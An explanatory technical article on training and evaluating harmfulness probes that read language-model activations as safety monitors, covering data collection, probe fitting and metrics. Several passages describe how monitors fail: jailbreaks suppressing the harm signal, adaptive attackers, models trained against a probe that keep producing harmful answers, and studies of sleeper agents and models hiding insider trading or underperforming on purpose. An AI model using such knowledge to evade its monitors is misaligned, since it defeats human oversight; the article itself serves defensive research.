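# Probes that detect harmfulness in language model activations: how they are trained, how scores are combined, and how they fail under attack

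## What a harmfulness probe is and why it is used

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to estimate whether a request to the model, or the model's answer, is harmful. Developers train the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless, then run it while people use the model. They usually define "harmful" narrowly. For example, the probes in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and those in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) target help with cyberattacks. When the probe's score passes a set threshold, the system can block the answer or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check.

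The usual alternative to a probe is an external classifier, a separate language model that processes the text and classifies it as harmful or harmless. A probe avoids most of that computation because it reuses the activations that the monitored model already produced when it processed the text.

### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published, is a typical case, with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). The 27-billion-parameter version replaces each token with a vector (a list of 5,376 numbers) and passes these vectors through 62 layers in turn.

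Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, followed by a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it received instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one token after one layer, so a request of 100 tokens gives 6,200 activations in this model, or about 33 million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The answer therefore also produces activations, one token at a time.

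For text, attention covers only the current and earlier words, so the activation at each word cannot reflect later ones. Many probes therefore read the end of a request, where the activation can reflect the whole request. For the same reason, a probe can monitor an answer as the model generates it without reprocessing earlier text.

### From an activation to a decision

The simplest probe is linear. It holds one weight for each number in the activation, plus a single offset, and computes

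z = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the offset. The dot product w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The raw score z is the logit. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and an offset of −0.5. The logit is then 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65. A logit of zero corresponds to p = 0.5, the default threshold, so this probe would flag the example. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms might raise the threshold to 0.9, which requires a logit of about 2.2, and the probe would no longer flag the example. The score p is a true probability only if about 65% of the items that score 0.65 are harmful. Probe scores often don't meet this condition, though p is commonly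 called a probability anyway.

Real activations are wider: Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied models whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. The weights still define one direction, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it. As Tsatsos points out, an activation can therefore move any distance at right angles to that direction without changing the score. Larger probes relax this restriction but need more parameters. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million parameters, still less than 0.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model they read.

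The formula above applies to a single activation. A request has many tokens, so the probe's builder has to decide which tokens and layers to read and how to combine the results into one score.

### Probing the request and probing the answer

Kramár and colleagues probe only the activations from the user's request. These are available before the model starts writing, so a flag can prevent any answer, but users can disguise the purpose of a request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the whole exchange as the model writes its answer, and they found that disguised requests often become detectable once the model starts to respond. Because each token attends to earlier ones, activations in the answer also carry information about the request, so the probe can score each passage in context.

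Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured a harmfulness signal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two mid-sized open models, both at the end of the request and during the answer. Some jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give help that its training taught it to refuse) suppressed the signal at the end of the request, but it returned while the model was producing the harmful answer. The recovery was weaker for one of the three attack types they tried, so probing the answer can catch some jailbreaks that probing the request misses, but not all of them. A probe on the answer must also flag harm before the answer is complete, and a single mistaken flag can cut off a harmless reply halfway through.

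### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Two rates describe a probe's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A test by Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, supplies a worked case. Karne took 647 harmful requests in an indirect wording, which implied the aim without stating it, and 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The threshold of a linear probe on the model Gemma-4-31B-IT was set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts. The published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

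| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 278 | 369 | 647 |
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is 278/647, or 43%, and the false positive rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. At these rates, if one request in a thousand were harmful, a million requests would yield about 430 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.91 but catches 43% of harmful items at a 1% false positive rate. The figures differ because AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a harmful and a harmless item, whereas recall at a 1% false positive rate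 depends on how many harmful items outscore all but the highest-scoring 1% of harmless ones. Recall at a low false positive rate is more informative for a monitor that screens ordinary traffic.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse many harmful requests without any monitor, so a harmfulness probe might only be detecting a coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmfulness and refusal are the same thing inside the model. Chat templates add a few formatting tokens after the user's request, so they read activations at both the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. They then looked at harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused.

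Activations at the end of the request tended to group by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped instead by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Zhao and colleagues then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

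That last result is weaker than it looks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* counted "No" as a refusal in this test, as its authors confirmed in an online discussion, so a push towards refusing could produce "No" however the model judged the request. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a push towards refusal alone would not cause it. The same discussion reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, which matters when collecting training data.

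Later work supports the separation between detecting harm and refusing, but also complicates it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in its late ones, along nearly perpendicular directions. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closest at middle depth and diverge in the late layers, so a probe builder cannot rely on the distinction at every layer. The two signals are also connected. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of activations between matched requests and found that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a single harm direction and to little of the model's broader moral content. Llama did not fit this pattern.

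The distinction matters for a monitor because flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway adds little protection. Karne sampled eight responses to each of the 647 indirect requests and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 and refused 307. The linear probe flagged 67% of the refused requests but only 21% of the answered ones. A reimplementation of Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector flagged 66% and 24%. So a detector built from harmful and harmless examples, with no reference to refusal, can still perform worst on the requests that the model answers, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. In this model, the harm signal itself was lower on those requests.

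### From studying layers to monitoring models

Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what each layer of an image-recognition network contributes by training a separate linear classifier on each layer's output to predict the image's label. They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so the probes, which they compared to thermometers, measured the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

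If a probe fails in such a study, that shows only that a linear classifier could not find the information at that layer. In 2023 researchers began using probes to detect things that a model's output might not reveal. Tsatsos traces this use to Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 work on detecting whether a statement is true. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* then described a probe that almost perfectly separated the prompts on which a deliberately sabotaged model would write insecure code from other prompts. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* extended the approach to cases where a model conceals insider trading or underperforms on purpose.

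A probe used for monitoring has to meet a different standard from one used for research. A researcher studying layers can learn from probes that are right 80% of the time, because the goal is to compare accuracy across layers. A monitor has to judge individual conversations, including ones unlike its training data and ones with users who want it to fail.

### What a probe costs

The main reason to accept that harder job is that a probe costs less to run than a second model. Kramár and colleagues note that screening every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds only its own arithmetic, because the monitored model already computes the activations.

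Cunningham and colleagues compare how many operations a linear probe and an external classifier need per token. A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a probe on all L layers of a model with width d needs 2 × L × d operations, or about 377,000 for 46 layers and a width of 4,096. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion, which is about 21,000 times as many. They attribute the 46 layers to Gemma 3 27B, but Ji lists that model as having 62 layers of width 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the classifier about 12,000 times as many, so the probe still requires far less computation.

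*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task, detecting conversations in which something serious is at stake. Its probes matched mid-sized language models with about a millionth of the compute. At a 1% false positive rate, though, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. Results like these explain why developers tend to use a probe as a first filter, followed by a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one such combined system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, which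 had no probe.

A probe takes little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internal activations. A company that rents a model through a text-only interface cannot use one.

Probes take little compute to run, but a useful safeguard must also detect harm in material unlike its training examples, at a false positive rate that users will tolerate, and must still do so when someone is trying to avoid detection. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee meeting the second. Kramár and colleagues built probes that perform comparably to language-model classifiers that need much more compute, but they report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A probe can also fail because the model was trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to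 satisfy a fixed probe shifted their activations to the harmless side of its boundary, while the models went on producing harmful answers.

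## Collecting and labelling the training examples

A probe learns what "harmful" means only from its training examples, so the builder must decide what to count as harmful, who or what labels each example, which harmless examples to include, and how many of each to collect. Real harmful conversations are scarce, especially on subjects such as bioweapons, so builders usually ask a language model to write most of the examples.

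### Deciding what counts as harmful

Anthropic defines harm with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content a model may and may not produce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives a sample for chemical weapons. It restricts acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and it permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. If a new threat appears, the developer edits the list and generates new examples from it.

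Cunningham and colleagues trained the probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* on an early version of this data. The set has about 70,000 prompts, of which half try to obtain information about making bioweapons and half are harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts from a constitution. The constitution also restricts teaching the model a new cipher, so a prompt can count as harmful without naming a weapon.

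The researchers then transformed the prompts by translating them, encoding them in ciphers, placing them in jailbreak templates or adding a ready-made opening for the assistant's answer. These transformations keep a prompt's meaning, so its original label still applies. To check that the probes had learned more than these particular transformations, the researchers tested them on separate data. About 4,000 harmful test prompts came from a fixed list of dangerous questions, some of them transformed in ways absent from the training set. Another 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

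### Assigning the labels

When builders ask a model to write examples, they label each one according to the request, so a prompt written for a restricted category is labelled harmful. Because the model doesn't always follow the request, builders also add checks. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, used a second prompted model to remove cases where the writing model had refused.

McKenzie and colleagues needed more checks than that. Their target, "high-stakes" conversations, is broader than harm, because it covers a patient asking for medical advice as well as a criminal asking for help. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for examples directly, it relied too heavily on particular words to convey the stakes. They therefore split the work into three steps:

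1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with similar lengths and the same subject area and type of user.
2. For each pair, it wrote two messages that a user might send, as alike as the situations allowed. The researchers varied the tone, length, style and language.
3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. The researchers removed messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a message and ignores their order, and removed the messages that contained the most of its telltale words.

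The resulting set had about 8,000 messages. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to gather evidence that a chemical plant is dumping waste illegally, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The first message is high-stakes but legitimate, so a probe trained on this set would need further data to detect harmfulness well.

McKenzie and colleagues report that even after filtering, a bag-of-words classifier labels 88.9% of their training data correctly, so a probe could still learn trigger words. Removing ambiguous messages makes the labels cleaner, but the researchers filtered their test sets in a similar way, so their results don't cover borderline conversations.

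They also compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 20 samples from each test set. A human reviewer agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of samples, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 78%. Agreement was lowest on a set of prompts that often require cultural background knowledge, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between reviewers. GPT-4o therefore labels clear cases about as consistently as a person does. But because it labelled both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by predicting what GPT-4o would label as high-stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

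*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) used a stricter check for a probe that detects harmful replies. A reply counted as harmful if it led to physical, psychological, financial or similar harm to a person. A language model judged every reply twice. Most of the data paired a harmful reply with a harmless one, and a pair was kept only if both judgements agreed and the two replies received opposite labels. People then checked 30–40% of the samples by hand.

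### Labels for whole exchanges, and soft labels

A label usually covers a whole prompt or a whole exchange (the request and the answer). This is a problem for a probe that scores an answer token by token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one then gives dangerous instructions. If every token gets the label of its exchange, the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. Ordinary training then pushes the probe's score on that paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

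Labelling each token would remove the contradiction, but someone would have to mark where the harm begins in every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps one label per exchange and changes the training loss so that tokens the probe scores as harmless carry little weight.

Cunningham and colleagues also replaced hard labels, which are either 0 or 1, with soft labels, which are probabilities assigned by a larger classifier. Their larger classifier was fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If it gives a borderline exchange 0.7, training pulls the probe's score towards 0.7 instead of 1, so the probe can learn that the case is uncertain. The probe also learns the larger classifier's mistakes. Hard labels from the synthetic pipeline worked about as well, so a builder without a large classifier probably loses little by using them.

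### Choosing the harmless examples

If every harmful example is about chemistry and every harmless one is about cooking or travel, a probe can separate them by topic and will flag chemistry homework. A constitution's list of permitted content is meant to prevent this. Sharma and colleagues' first system, which used fine-tuned language models rather than probes, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. After they expanded the list, reset the thresholds and added more transformations, a system for the same weapons domain refused about 1.74%. Because they made these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the harmless examples. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless queries collected from contractors rather than from their own users.

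Three of Checkervarty's four harmfulness datasets control for topic more directly by including each user prompt twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that responds only to the topic of the prompt can't do better than chance on these pairs.

The problem is especially severe in cybersecurity, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues therefore included hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short examples, which include requests to explain how a past breach worked, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from people using educational security platforms. A second group consists of synthetic multi-turn conversations that seem to be building towards an attack but never become malicious.

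Kramár and colleagues also varied the sources across three splits of the data: a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing its threshold, and a test set for the final measurement.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Traffic from one Google service | Another service, no coding | Another service, coding only |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
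| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary prompts and long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split, and every test set contains a different kind of data from the training and validation sets, so a probe can't score well just by recognising the style of one source. The researchers built the long attacks by placing short harmful requests inside large amounts of code. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 contained requests from the short-attack training data. The researchers removed these, leaving 436 for testing.

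The training set is small, with 3,175 examples in its published breakdown: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The breakdown lists no hard negatives, although Kramár and colleagues say they trained on them, so it is unclear how many they used.

Even after training, hard negatives caused more false alarms than ordinary prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that they prompted for the same task, flagged 0.2%, 6.7% and 13.1%. A test on ordinary traffic alone would have missed most of these false alarms, which would mainly affect security professionals and students.

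### How many examples a probe needs

Cunningham and colleagues trained the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on about a quarter of their exchanges, because training on more did not improve it. These exchanges are a different dataset from the 70,000 prompts described above. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuned language models caught more jailbreaks as the training data grew. The linear probe probably benefited less from extra data because it fits only one weight for each number in the activation, while fine-tuning adjusts a whole network.

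Checkervarty tested how many examples a probe needs by training probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. A harmfulness probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained on conversations written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.65 with 10 examples, 0.85 with 30, 0.89 with 80 and 0.91 with 590. AUROC levelled off at between 110 and 350 examples, depending on which of four models wrote the conversations. Probes on two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, were still improving at 590. Recall at a low false positive rate may keep rising after AUROC has levelled off, so a monitor may need more examples than one would estimate from AUROC alone.

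The number depends largely on how well one kind of conversation prepares the probe for another. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, which gave a transfer AUROC, T. For generated conversations, T was 0.98 for high-stakes probes and 0.86 for harmfulness probes. A rough formula turns this into a budget:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds, and R is how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set containing only the kind being tested. If transfer is perfect, T and R are both 1. If transfer is no better than guessing, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so the builder needs a full set of examples for each kind. With four kinds and a T of 0.86, R is about 1.8. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value in 8 of 13 cases with generated data and 12 of 14 with real data. That is accurate enough for planning, and a builder can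 compute T before seeing any real traffic.

More synthetic data doesn't fix a mismatch with real conversations. Checkervarty's harmfulness probes scored between 0.86 and 0.91 when trained on 590 synthetic examples, but the same type of probe scored at least 0.98 when trained on data from the test sources. McKenzie and colleagues' probes showed a similar gap, scoring above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and about 0.92 on outside datasets.

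A few examples from the setting where the probe will be used can narrow this gap. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on their synthetic set, then trained it further on samples from the same sources as their test data, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Performance improved with as few as 32 samples, and with more, the probe outperformed their best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. When there were few of these samples, a probe trained on them alone did much worse than one also trained on the synthetic set, and the synthetic set helped even with 256 samples.

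### When only a few harmful examples exist

People building a probe sometimes have thousands of harmless (negative) conversations but only a handful of confirmed harmful (positive) ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) examines whether to use all the negative examples or discard most of them to keep the classes equal. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested spam detection with 1,750 negative examples and honesty detection with 340. Neither task is harmfulness detection, and they note that spam is an easy concept for modern models.

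With 1 to 10 positive examples, keeping all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged across the five best probes. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. For the linear probes, the loss was weighted so that the few positives counted as much as the many negatives.

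The advantage did not clearly carry over to new material. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email spam probes on text messages, again with 1 to 10 positives, keeping all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. A harmfulness monitor will also be used on unfamiliar material, so its builder should check recall on a separate source before deciding to keep all the negatives.

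They also tried upsampling, in which a language model writes new positives modelled on the real ones. On the spam task, using GPT-4o-mini to double the number of positives raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding the set 10 or 20 times made performance worse, especially when they started from very few real examples. This was probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. The software rejected exact duplicates, but the researchers still found some very similar emails when they read the generated ones.

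## Fitting a mean-difference, logistic-regression or MLP probe

The builder runs each labeled example through the language model and saves the activations. Suppose for now that each example supplies one activation x, from one layer and one token, and that its label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Fitting a linear probe means choosing weights w and an offset b that give harmful examples higher logits than harmless ones. A mean-difference probe computes its weights directly from the average harmful activation and the average harmless activation. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the labels. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is fitted by the same kind of search, but it can learn a curved boundary between the two classes.

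### The mean-difference probe

The procedure has three steps:

1. Average the activations of the harmful training examples to get μ₁, and those of the harmless ones to get μ₀.
2. Subtract one average from the other: w = μ₁ − μ₀.
3. Put the default boundary halfway between the two averages: b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

A mean-difference probe requires no optimisation and has no settings to tune. Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed the method as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth*, to separate true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models. It did about as well as logistic regression on datasets that the probes had not been trained on.

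A mean-difference probe ignores how much examples vary within each class. If both classes vary widely along a coordinate, that coordinate can classify individual examples poorly even when the class averages differ a lot.

### Correcting for the spread within each class

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, corrects for that scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

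Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, measured around each class's own average. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on directions in which the examples scatter widely. The resulting direction gives scores with the largest possible ratio of between-class to within-class variance. If the scatter is the same in every direction, LDA gives the mean-difference direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

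For example, suppose there are two coordinates, and the harmless average is (0, 0) and the harmful average is (2, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and Gaussian, with variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). The plain mean-difference direction is (2, 1). Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the correction divides each entry by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The gap between the averages is larger in the first coordinate, but it is only one standard deviation there, compared with two in the second.

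Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out the textbook formula that turns a direction into an AUROC when the scores in each class are Gaussian. With δ for the difference between the averages,

SNR = w · δ / √(wᵀΣw)  and  AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

The numerator of this signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the two classes' average scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The same assumptions also give the recall at a 1% false positive rate:

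| Direction w | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation of scores | SNR | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (2, 1), mean difference | 5 | 4.03 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 14% |
| (0, 1), second coordinate only | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| (0.5, 4), corrected | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.94 | 46% |

The plain mean-difference probe does worse here than a probe that ignores the first coordinate. For example, a harmless request at (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from its class average, which is not unusual. With the boundary at the midpoint, both the plain and the corrected probe have an offset of −2.5. The plain probe gives the request a logit of 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and flags it, while the corrected probe gives it 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and does not flag it.

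The method used to fit a direction can also affect how well it detects real harmful requests, more so on some models than on others. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted LDA directions on 12 models. On the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, the LDA direction had an AUROC of 0.975 and detected 65% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. A direction found by optimisation had an AUROC of 0.988 and detected 83% at the same false positive rate. On a Llama-3.2 model, the two directions performed identically.

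### Logistic regression

Logistic regression passes the logit through the sigmoid to get the score p, and looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the n training examples:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here Σᵢ means "sum over the examples". A harmful example that scores 0.65 adds −ln 0.65 = 0.43 to the sum. A harmless example with the same score adds −ln 0.35 = 1.05, and one that scores 0.99 adds −ln 0.01 = 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the sum.

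An optimiser starts from initial weights, often all zeros, and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. Each example affects the adjustment in proportion to its error, pᵢ − yᵢ. Examples that the probe scores correctly and confidently have almost no influence, and those near the boundary or on the wrong side have the most. A mean difference instead weights every example in a class equally.

In the two-coordinate example, logistic regression approaches the corrected direction as the training set grows. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and are equally common, the log-odds that an activation x is harmful are Σ⁻¹δ · x plus a constant. In the example, the log-odds are 0.5x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5. Logistic regression models them as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so with enough data it recovers the weights 0.5 and 4 without computing a covariance matrix. Real activations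 need not be Gaussian, but Ying and colleagues found that scores within a class were close to Gaussian in the models they studied. They also got nearly the same answer whether they compared other probes with a logistic-regression direction or an LDA direction.

One choice that affects the fit is whether to standardise the activations, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Tsatsos standardises so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a method for tuning logistic probes, computes the averages and standard deviations from the training examples alone, because using the test examples would leak information about them into the probe.

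Standardising also does part of the covariance correction. In the two-coordinate example, a mean difference taken after standardising both coordinates over the whole training set has an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.943 for the full correction. The gap is small because those coordinates are uncorrelated. Standardising rescales each coordinate separately, so it can't correct for correlations between coordinates. Correcting for those requires the full covariance matrix or a fitted probe.

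The other choice is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The Python library scikit-learn, which many of these studies use, minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of the examples' losses)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A smaller C makes the penalty relatively more important and shrinks the weights further towards zero. Tsatsos standardises and keeps the library's default of C = 1. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), which tests harmfulness probes across languages, standardises and uses C = 0.05. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses C = 1 without standardising.

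Without standardisation, the same value of C can regularise probes on different models to very different degrees. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average within-class variance of a coordinate is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A probe on the Gemma activations can reach large logits with tiny weights, so a penalty that restrains the Llama probe would hardly affect the Gemma one. Anyone who copies a value of C from another study should therefore copy its preprocessing too.

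### Fitting with few examples

Probes usually have more weights than training examples. Tsatsos, for instance, had 450 labelled prompts and activations with at least 3,584 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe has learned to detect harm.

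Logistic regression also has a numerical problem when some weight vector w separates the classes. Scaling w up always makes the predictions more confident and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. *RAPTOR* adds a penalty on large weights for this reason, and uses validation data to choose its strength for each model, layer and concept. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. That boundary depends on a few extreme examples and can tilt away from the concept the builder wants. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which an unrelated feature, whose direction partly overlaps with the truth direction, pulls logistic regression away from the truth direction but leaves the mean difference aligned with it.

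The covariance correction has a similar weakness. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated variance in some directions is exactly zero and the matrix has no inverse. Variance estimates close to zero can also distort the probe. Suppose a coordinate is unrelated to harm, but in 20 training examples it happens to differ slightly between the classes and hardly vary within them. The correction divides by that tiny variance and gives the coordinate a large weight. A mean-difference probe would give it a small weight because it uses only the two class averages, which can be estimated from a small sample more reliably than a covariance matrix.

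The usual remedy is a compromise between the two directions. Sadeghi and Becker use

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every coordinate's variance. A very large λ gives the plain mean difference and a very small one gives close to the full correction. A natural middle value is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example τ is 2.125, and setting λ to τ gives the direction (0.33, 0.42) and an AUROC of 0.87, between the 0.81 and 0.94 of the extremes.

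They fitted this family on three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with fewer examples than coordinates. The tasks were telling true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. On held-out examples, directions with λ near τ reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Neither task is harm detection, but the gap is wide enough that having few examples is a weak reason on its own to prefer the plain mean difference, because a properly shrunk correction also works with few examples.

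Logistic regression has the same range of behaviour, with C in place of λ. When all the weights are zero, every example scores 0.5, and if the classes are the same size, the first gradient step is along μ₁ − μ₀. A penalty strong enough to hold the weights near zero (a small C) therefore keeps the probe close to the mean difference. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) confirms this for harm probes. At the smallest C tried, the logistic direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the mean difference.

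In that experiment, cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation) gave no basis for choosing C, because with 100 examples per class every value scored an AUROC of about 1. A program that took the first of the tied values would have picked the smallest C and returned a mean-difference probe without anyone having decided to use one. Validation examples from a different source would be harder and could break the tie.

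In the same study, with 2,000 training examples, a mean-difference direction read at the end of the request detected harm with an AUROC of 0.741, while a learned direction reached 0.806. More data did not reliably improve the mean-difference direction. At the end of the full prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.736 as the curated training set grew.

A better argument for the plain mean difference is that it can work better on unfamiliar data. Marks and Tegmark recommend the covariance correction for test data from the same distribution as the training data, because the measured scatter applies only to that distribution. Suppose that in deployment the variance of the second coordinate rises from 0.25 to 4, perhaps because real users write in more varied ways than the model that generated the training set. The corrected direction (0.5, 4) relies heavily on that coordinate, so its AUROC drops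 from 0.94 to 0.67, while that of the plain direction (2, 1) drops only from 0.81 to 0.79. A builder who expects a shift like this can keep a mean-difference probe as a comparison and test both probes on data from a separate source.

### What a linear probe cannot detect

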